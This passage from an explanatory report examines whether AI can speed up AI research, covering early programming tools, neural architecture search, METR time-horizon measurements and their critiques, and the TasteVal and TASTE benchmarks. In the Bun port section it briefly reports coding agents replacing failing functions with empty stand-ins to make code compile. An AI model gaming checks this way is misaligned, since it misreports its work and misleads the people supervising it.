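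The uneven abilities of current models fit this view, but they don't establish it for research as a whole. The agents in the two-paper experiment were excellent at engineering but failed at research, partly because they managed time, money and instructions badly. Those weaknesses would hurt them in almost any job. Developers may be able to fix the weaknesses with training specific to AI research. If they can fix them only by making models better at managing work in general, Erdil and Barnett's objection regains much of its force.

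### "All" and "enough"

Erdil's longest forecasts, such as the timeline of about 30 years that Erdil defended on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, were for AI that could do "literally everything" people can do remotely. They are compatible with AI doing most AI research far sooner. By November 2026 the dispute had shifted to the software intelligence explosion, which Erdil named as the main disagreement with Kokotajlo. Patel heard Erdil give it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years.

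To replace all its researchers, a company would need AI that could handle every essential step of their work, including steps that nobody thinks to list. A single missing skill could stall the work, so the objection is strong against full replacement. But AI that broad would already have many of the abilities that faster progress was supposed to supply. A narrower AI could arrive earlier but would leave more for its successors to learn, and Reed doubts they could learn it without practice in the wider economy. The breadth that AI research requires therefore affects both when the speed-up starts and how far AI still has to go afterwards. Automating AI research would save no time only if the required AI were almost fully general.

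Doubling the pace of progress takes much less than near-general intelligence, because a company's staff can go on choosing the questions and judging the answers. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects that people will probably still be better than AI at many important subtasks even at parity, the point where losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people.

What counts as "enough" then depends on how much AI progress comes from work with a measurable target. AI as Normal Technology treats this as an open question. It accepts that agents can speed up narrow work, such as making existing models more efficient, but doubts that this leads to explosive progress. If Clark is right that the field advances mostly through engineering, AI that still relies on people to choose its research questions could shorten timelines considerably.

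## What earlier programming tools did to the pace of research

Programmers have been automating parts of their own work since the 1950s, and sceptics see AI coding tools as the latest in a long series. Toner and colleagues report that some observers find using AI in work that people still direct no more remarkable than using a modern programming language instead of machine code, or a spreadsheet instead of paper. Sceptics reason that earlier tools made programmers several times as productive without causing an explosion, so another large gain in coding need not cause one either. The strength of this argument depends on how similar AI tools are to the earlier ones.

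### Languages, libraries and frameworks

The first programmers wrote machine code, the basic instructions that a particular computer carries out. John Backus, who led the IBM team that developed the programming language FORTRAN, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that in the early 1950s programming and debugging accounted for up to three-quarters of the cost of running a computer. FORTRAN let people write something close to ordinary algebra, which a program called a compiler translated into machine code.

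*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who wrote a job in four hours using 47 FORTRAN statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first run gave a wrong answer, but he traced the error to one statement and corrected it. He guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Assuming eight-hour days and excluding debugging, that is about a sixfold saving. This is a single estimate published by FORTRAN's developers, but later opinion agrees with it. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM, reports in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

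Programmers adopted FORTRAN quickly. In *Automatic Programming* (1958), Backus reports that after a year and a half, FORTRAN was thought to produce over half the instructions written at some 60 sites with an IBM 704 computer. Yet almost 30 years later, Brooks still described projects that ran late and over budget, and managers who wanted software costs to fall as fast as hardware costs. Programmers had probably used much of the gain in productivity to write larger and more ambitious programs.

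Interactive computing removed a different kind of labour. Programmers used to submit their programs and wait for the computer to work through a batch of jobs, and they had forgotten the details by the time the results came back. Time-sharing let many people use one machine at once and get answers immediately. Brooks calls the improvement major, though smaller than the one from high-level languages. He points out that it has a limit, because people can't notice any further gain once the computer responds within about 100 milliseconds.

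Libraries save people from rewriting code that already exists. FORTRAN II let scientists compile part of a program separately and give it to colleagues elsewhere. *The empire that its creator repudiated* (2026), a blog history of the language, credits this feature with the spread of shared scientific libraries in the mid-1960s. Anyone with an internet connection can now use open-source libraries in the same way. Brooks reckons that *n* copies of a piece of software multiply its developers' productivity by *n*. That multiplier would be enormous for a popular library, but many of its users would never have written the code themselves, so it is a poor measure of how much faster their research went.

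Frameworks such as PyTorch removed a chore specific to machine learning. To train a neural network, the training algorithm needs to know how much the error *L* would change if it slightly changed each weight *w*, one of the network's adjustable numbers. If the weight affects an intermediate value *h*, which affects the output *y*, the chain rule of calculus gives:

d*L*/d*w* = d*L*/d*y* × d*y*/d*h* × d*h*/d*w*

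To train a neural network, researchers used to work out long products of derivatives by hand, turn them into code, and repeat both steps whenever they changed the design. A framework with automatic differentiation records the operations the network performs and multiplies the derivatives itself, so a researcher trying a new architecture only has to write down how it computes its output.

These frameworks spread during the 2010s. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An average over the whole period can't show whether progress sped up when researchers adopted the frameworks, or how fast it would have been without them.

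Engineers drew the first computer chips by hand, but no team could place and connect the billions of transistors on a modern chip without software, which itself runs on earlier chips. Brooks notes that the price-performance of computer hardware had improved by six orders of magnitude in 30 years, or a doubling about every 18 months. He attributes this to a change in manufacturing, from assembling parts to an industrial process. Design software helped engineers use the extra transistors, but hardware progress stayed roughly exponential even with computers helping to design computers.

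### Brooks's ceiling

Brooks had a general explanation for why the gains from such tools taper off. He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty is to specify, design and test a set of interlocking concepts: the data, the relationships among them and the operations on them. The accidental difficulties come from expressing those concepts in a form that a machine can run. Machine code, slow turnaround and incompatible file formats are all accidental difficulties, and the most successful tools had reduced only difficulties of this kind.

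This limits the gain from better tools. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of a programmer's time, a tool that eliminates all of it makes the programmer 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. The programmer's speed doubles if accidental work took half the time, and a tenfold gain is possible only if it took at least nine-tenths. Brooks believed that by 1986 the conceptual work took most of the time, and he predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

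The formula also explains why successive tools tend to achieve less. If high-level languages made programmers five times as fast by removing accidental work alone, at least 80% of the effort of writing machine code must have been accidental. A later language could remove only the accidental work that remained. Brooks therefore expected Ada, a much-promoted language of the 1980s, to be useful but to help far less than the first high-level languages had.

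Brooks thought the same limit would apply to AI. "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it," he wrote, and he expected little from programs that write other programs. He knew of exceptions, such as programs that generate sorting routines, but these worked because a few parameters described the problem and people already knew many methods of solving it. He found it hard to imagine how the approach could extend to ordinary software.

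Brooks's view on that point is now out of date, because AI agents write many kinds of program from plain-language descriptions. They also do some of the design and testing, which he counted as essential. His ceiling applies to tools that leave the essential work to people, so it doesn't set a fixed limit on AI. But he called deciding precisely what to build the hardest single part of the job, and engineers who use agents still list it among their bottlenecks. He also argued that clients cannot fully specify a product until they have tried some versions of it. This applies even more to research, where nobody knows in advance what the result should be.

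### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search is the closest precedent for AI that does AI research because, unlike compilers and frameworks, it selects a neural network's design. It belongs to a wider field called automated machine learning, or AutoML, which aims to automate choices that specialists would otherwise make by trial and error.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le set off the modern wave of this work with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their system had a controller, itself a neural network, that wrote out a string of symbols describing a new network. The system then trained that "child" network and measured its accuracy on data it had not trained on. The accuracy *R* served as the reward, and the controller's own training aimed to maximise its expected value:

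*J*(θ) = E[*R*]

Here θ stands for the controller's weights. As in the training of today's coding models, choices that did better than average became more likely.

The search took a great deal of computing because each trial meant training a whole network, which could take hours. Zoph and Le used 800 graphics chips (GPUs), but later surveys differ on how long they ran. *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (2023) gives two weeks, *Neural Architecture Search: A Survey* (2018) three to four weeks, and *AutoML* (2019) 28 days, so the total was roughly 270,000 to 540,000 GPU hours. The resulting networks were competitive on two standard benchmarks, one of small images and one of English text.

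A follow-up paper, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), tested how much the learning contributed by comparing the trained controller with a program that picked designs at random from the same set, using the same amount of computing power. The controller's best network was more accurate by just over one percentage point, and its top 25 were also better on average. That is a real advantage on a mature benchmark, but random choice came close enough to suggest that much of the credit belonged to the people who chose the building blocks the search could use.

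Researchers soon made the search take far less computing time. *AutoML* describes a method that treats all the candidates as parts of one large network, so they can share weights instead of each training from scratch. Dong and Yang (2019), in *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours*, found a way to search by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the networks. Their search matched the state of the art on the image benchmark in four GPU hours, while earlier approaches had needed more than 3,000. Ignoring differences between chips, the GPU time needed had fallen by a factor of more than 60,000 from the original search in about three years.

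Neural architecture search became an active research area, but it did not lead to runaway progress. People designed the transformer and invented the search methods that needed less compute. The controller could only combine parts its designers had supplied, and its task gave it no way to improve the search method. The original method also needed networks small enough to train thousands of times, which rules out frontier models. An AI agent that reads papers and writes its own code is not limited to a fixed set of parts, but it still has to find out whether its ideas work at full scale.

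### Why no explosion followed

The sceptics are right that large gains from earlier tools didn't cause an explosion in AI progress, but that doesn't show the tools had little effect on its pace. Researchers tend to use up the easiest ideas first, so a field may need more and more research effort just to keep improving at a constant rate. Better tools can supply part of the extra effort. Eth and Davidson account for the growing need for effort by comparing the rate of AI software progress with growth in the number of researchers working on it.

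Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more work than the one before. To keep doubling its efficiency every eight months, a field has to do 50% more work in each eight-month period than in the last. It could do this by adding 30% more researchers each period and using better tools to make each of them 15% more productive. A chart of the field's progress would show a smooth exponential with no acceleration, even though a third of the speed depended on improving tools. If the tools stopped improving, the doublings would eventually come about 12 months apart.

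In the same example, a single fivefold gain, like the one Brooks reports for high-level languages, would eventually put the field about four doublings ahead of where it would have been without it. Doublings would then come every eight months again. A one-time gain moves progress forward by a fixed amount, and only tools that improve at an increasing rate can keep speeding it up.

AI might be such a tool, because it speeds up the research that improves it. Earlier tools had weaker versions of this loop. Programmers use compilers to write better compilers, and engineers use PyTorch to train the models that now write code. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay (passage reproduced in Choe Lab, 2021) that simple tools make it possible to create complex ones. He argued that recursive self-improvement happens this way, across a whole civilisation and not within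 one mind.

In all these loops, however, a person had to decide what to build next. A compiler can compile its own source code, and the new version may run faster, but it will apply the same optimisations as the old one. Today's agents can choose their own next step within a task, such as which bug to look for after a test fails, but people still choose most of the research questions. The past record is therefore good evidence that faster coding alone won't cause a runaway process. It is weaker evidence against a substantial speed-up. If METR is right that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, AI has already had a more visible effect than the earlier tools did.

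### The port of Bun

Recent rewrites of large programs show how much more of the work agents can do. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code in May 2026 from the language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. One engineer supervised the work, which took 11 days.

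Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude, working out how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the first copy's reasoning. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and at that point nothing compiled. The copies fixed some 16,000 compiler errors and then worked through the failing tests. Sumner merged the result once every test passed on all six platforms. The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed.

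The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, though Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic staff don't have to pay. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At 250 working days a year, that is nearly 70 times the human labour actually used, far more than the tenfold gain that Brooks thought no single tool would deliver.

Yet the port fits Brooks's formula well. A gain of that size is possible only if more than 98% of the work can be automated, and a port comes close to that because the design already exists. Sumner wanted a "mechanical port" that changed the program's behaviour as little as possible. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they could check the new version exactly as they had checked the old one, with over a million assertions on some platforms. The agents still needed supervision. When Sumner asked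 for code that compiled, they began replacing the functions that failed with empty stand-ins, and he had to change their instructions.

The figure of 70 also overstates what the project gained, since Sumner says that without AI the team would have kept fixing bugs one at a time and never spent a year on the rewrite. The new version fixes 128 bugs, uses less memory and runs a few per cent faster. It also affects AI development, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. The agent now starts 10% faster on Linux, but Sumner writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the change.

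A port succeeds if it behaves the same as the old version, but a researcher with an idea for a new training method wants something that doesn't exist yet and has no old version to check it against.

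## Tests of coding and research engineering against human experts

To score work that has no existing version to copy, evaluators can set a target and leave the method open. METR did this with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks it published in November 2024. One task is to write a faster kernel, and another is to predict the best settings for a large training run from small experiments. Each task comes with a weak starting solution, and a program scores what the person or AI agent submits.

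The winner depended on how much time both sides had. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best one, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents produced and tested solutions much faster than people, but gained less from extra time. These agents ran on 2024 models and are long out of date. METR's next measure used task length as its scale.

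### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, including the seven from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, at eight hours, was to achieve a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

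METR first timed people on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For the 21 tasks with no human attempts, METR used its researchers' estimates. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure. On the RE-Bench tasks, which give a range of scores, success meant reaching the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

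The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. σ turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours, so its odds are even midway between those lengths on a logarithmic scale. The model's time horizon is therefore four hours, which is four times as long as one hour and a quarter as long as 16. This holds even if the test contained no four-hour task.

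In this example, the model is 80% reliable only on tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), considers a simple explanation. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake for each minute a task would take a human, its chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon. Ord also points out that the time a task takes people doesn't fully explain how hard it is for AI. Models fail some spatial puzzles that people solve in moments, and computers can quickly do some jobs that would take people extremely long.

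METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. People often mistake the horizon for how long an agent can run unattended. A model's success rate varies among tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore more useful to a company than it sounds, if its engineers can learn which tasks the model handles well.

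### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months over this period (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). They trusted this trend more than the figure for any one model, because unusually easy test tasks would lengthen every model's horizon but have little effect on the growth rate.

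The original tasks soon became too easy for the models, because only 14 of them took people eight hours or more. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, 31 of them that long. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even this set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of the tasks.

A nearly saturated test gives very imprecise results. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace of growth, going from the low end of that interval to the high end would take more than a year. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the test had few long tasks and METR had often guessed how long they would take people. The raw results are easier to interpret. Of 19 software engineering tasks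 that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 completed 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Replacing the tasks with 50 new ones of 32 hours, each attempted by two people, would require 3,200 hours of human attempts, more than the total in the original study.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from longer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold under the old seven-month trend. Two years after RE-Bench, human experts no longer have a dependable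 lead on coding and optimisation tasks, where the aim is to make something run as fast or score as high as possible. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on these tasks.

The acceleration looks less sudden beside more recent figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the doubling time was about four months in the plot that the update replaced, and that models remained weaker on tasks requiring judgement. In January, Cotra's median guess for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called that much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January guess. But Cotra was forecasting results on tasks like the old ones, and METR has since made the test harder,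 so the March guess could still have been right about the old kind of task.

### Whose working time

The people METR times are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task with little context, much as a new employee or a freelancer would. To check how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors problems from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI agents did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

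This is a serious limitation for AI companies, because their researchers know their own code very well. A model with a 27-hour horizon might succeed half the time at work that would take such a researcher only 1.5 to 5.5 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, this 5- to 18-fold difference would delay the models in reaching any given level by roughly 8 to 15 months, but would not slow their rate of growth.

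In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's measurements of how long humans take to complete tasks are too poor to support any conclusion. Witkin estimates that about three people completed each task in HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks. METR found these people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour. They could earn bonuses for successful attempts and for the fastest ones, but Witkin thinks most would still have earned more by working slowly. METR's confidence intervals omit all this uncertainty because METR computed them by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts, treating the human times as exact.

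One of these errors may instead make the models look worse. METR measures how long a task takes using only successful human attempts, and on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. When many people failed a task, the recorded time comes from those who found it easiest, so the task may look shorter than it would be for a typical expert.

Defenders of the graph reply that if every task time is wrong by the same factor, the growth rate doesn't change. Witkin answers that the factor may differ between tasks, because a specialist might save only a little time on a short task and a great deal on a long one. Suppose the horizon in contractor time rises from one hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings, while a specialist would have needed half an hour for the first task and two hours for the second. In specialist time the horizon has doubled only twice, so each doubling has taken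 twice as long. A distortion that large would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about seven. Witkin gives good reasons to expect some distortion but doesn't measure it, and even in this example the horizon more than triples every year.

Witkin also identified 35 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's study and found that 11 had public solutions, which may have been in the models' training data. If so, the models' scores would be raised on some tasks more than others, and no correction to the human times would remove that effect.

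### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues list other ways most of them are easier than real work: the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. They rated the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones.

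Witkin notes that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks METR should have made that its main result. However, Kwa and colleagues found that models were improving at a similar pace on both halves and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier one. The newest of those models date from early 2025, so the 30% figure is out of date. It is still uncertain whether the trend holds for work much messier than anything in the test.

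Passing a test is also easier than producing work that colleagues would accept. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real problems from open-source projects and scores their solutions by whether the project's tests pass. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions by recent agents. In a real project, an agent could read the reviewers' objections and try again, so some of the rejected solutions might need only another revision. In separate work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work showed that the newest models still have this problem to some degree.

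In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimated METR time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts.

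Naam's estimates for these models come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, rather than from METR's own measurements. They extend METR's trend beyond the range its older tasks could measure. If the companies measure a task by how long their own experienced staff would take, the gap METR found between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18, and messier work could explain much of the rest. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of project a company can hand over to AI. The slower growth is harder to explain this way, because a constant difference between the two kinds of task would leave the growth rates equal.

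Cotra raises a problem that works in the opposite direction. METR counts only work that nobody could easily split up, so 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems are still a one-hour task. Debugging a failing test is a single piece of work, but people normally divide a project of several months among a team, so few projects may be year-long in METR's sense. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since a team benefits when everyone understands the whole project, and splitting six months of work cleanly enough might take two months. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software. Forecasters who use time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive therefore have to guess what time horizon would be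 enough, and it may be weeks instead of years.

### Measuring an entire research job

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) finds that even within AI research, current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and do little to test whether AI can come up with ideas or decide which to pursue.

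Running experiments can also require more than good code. Engineers watching a large training run rely on rules of thumb and sometimes have to intervene immediately. Chan and colleagues found little data on how much AI helps with this. The skill would be hard to test because a mistake in a large training run can waste weeks of computing, while an agent that makes a mistake in a benchmark can usually try something else.

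It is also unclear how a high score translates into faster research. Suppose a task takes an engineer eight hours by hand, or one hour to describe to an agent and two hours to check the result. If the result is always good enough, the engineer spends three hours instead of eight, a speedup of about 2.7 times. If half the results are not good enough and the engineer has to redo those tasks by hand, the average is seven hours and the gain nearly disappears. A better model would help, but so would quicker checking or knowing in advance which tasks to hand over, and a time horizon measures neither of these.

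Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to record what happens in their own research as well as running benchmarks. They propose tracking how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it distributes its computing power and how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions. They also propose measuring the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than people. They warn that none of these measures tracks automation perfectly. A company might spend more on computing simply because it is training larger models. But if its researchers were also writing less code and spending more of their day checking agents' work, that would be much better evidence that AI was taking over the engineering.

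## Tests of research judgement

As agents make code quicker to write, a research team's progress depends more on which experiments it chooses. Suppose a team has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month and one idea in 50 works, so it finds two improvements a month. If its chips are already busy, agents that write the code in minutes won't raise that number. If the team chose better ideas and one in 25 worked, it would find four, as if it had doubled its computing power for experiments. Experiment design matters too, because a team learns little from a failed experiment if it can't tell whether the idea or the test was at fault.

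Research taste includes choosing problems, designing experiments, and judging proposals before anyone has run an experiment. An AI could be good at some of these skills and bad at others. AI has done best at designing experiments, which is also the easiest of the three to score.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design experiments and learn from the results when given a fixed research problem. It splits the work between two agents to keep coding skill out of the comparison. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and cannot run code for it. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. Another model checks that the Researcher's descriptions don't leave research decisions to the Coder.

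The benchmark has eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one that they left out of the benchmark. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or fragments of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts clean text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how strictly to filter out spam and cookie notices, and which choices to test first.

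Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and could last up to 120 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same budgets and the same Coder. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This is a demanding standard, because each model's result is an average over six attempts.

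The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours

Both figures refer to the same score, the lower of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert's score after 40 hours is one the model reached after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, so an expert needed less than three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

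Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 probably beats the best expert, but the margin is uncertain. This is mostly because there were only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

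A multiplier of 2.3 means reaching the expert's result in less than half the time on the same chip. A company couldn't necessarily manage with less than half as many chips, because each experiment in TasteVal builds on the last, whereas a larger cluster mostly lets a team run more experiments at once.

### Why the two trends differ

Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before then. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured final scores, regardless of how much compute a model used, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's result scores 1. Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration.

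The measures can diverge because research usually brings diminishing returns. An expert may make most of the progress in the first few hours and spend the rest of the time on small gains. Suppose that an expert's score rises quickly to 0.5 and then climbs slowly, and that successive models double their final scores every 14.6 months:

| Model's final score | Time the expert took to reach it | Compute multiplier |
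|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 hour | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 0.05 |
| 1 | 40 hours | 1 |

Going from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the compute multiplier once. Going from 0.5 to 1 takes the same 14.6 months but multiplies it by 20, which is more than four doublings, or one every 3.4 months. In this example, the multiplier suddenly accelerates even though final scores improve at a constant rate.

These invented numbers show that a three-month doubling need not mean that models' ideas began improving five times as fast, though they don't prove that the real acceleration came about this way. The savings are valuable to a company short of chips however they arise, but the final scores are the better guide to whether models are finding results that experts would not have reached.

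### Taste or tuning

In every TasteVal task, the Researcher can see a score and try to raise it. Scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes. One could object that these tasks test skill at optimising a metric, which is only part of research taste and the part that reinforcement learning trains most directly. Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this, noting that their tasks are easy to verify by design and don't require anyone to pick a problem worth solving.

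To check how original the solutions were, they also had an AI judge sort 540 of the models' final submissions by whether they followed a known recipe, combined known parts, changed one of the parts or invented a new one. None invented a new part, and none of the experts' submissions did either. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known parts, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed a part. So Opus 5.5 beat the experts at the kind of work they did in 40 chip hours, but this is little evidence of which of them would be more likely to invent something as important as the transformer.

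To find out how much the visible score helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the tasks. The Researcher knew that a score existed but not how it was calculated, so it had to find its own way to measure progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see their scores. If the drops are real, though, about half of the models' efficiency depended on someone else defining success. The two models lost similar proportions, so there is no sign that models improve more slowly from one version to the next when the score is hidden, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

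The transcripts showed a weakness in how models interpret results. Training the same model twice with different random numbers gives slightly different scores. The people who made the strongest attempts measured this variation at the start and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was just this variation. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. Because of this bundling, it seldom abandoned an idea halfway through.

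Models are improving more slowly at predicting results, a skill that would let them skip experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same project. The accuracy of the best predictions was about halfway between that of repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, models would not close 90% of that gap until October 2030.

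### Judging proposals

Researchers often have to choose between projects long before there is anything to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which is unrelated to TasteVal, tested whether models make these choices as experienced AI safety researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, each in response to a question such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail in real use. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

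At first, two researchers comparing the same proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but more came from different expectations about whether a technique would work or different views of what makes research valuable. They therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

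The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Almost all the models were within the range expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking means little. Still, there is no sign of the rapid improvement seen in TasteVal.

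Some of the failure came from the models focusing on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Developers might be able to correct a bias like this fairly easily.

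TASTE also can't show whether the researchers' opinions were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have been more informative. It rewards agreement with those opinions, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. But the models' answers give little reason to think they had better judgement. Some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order.

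### Choosing the question

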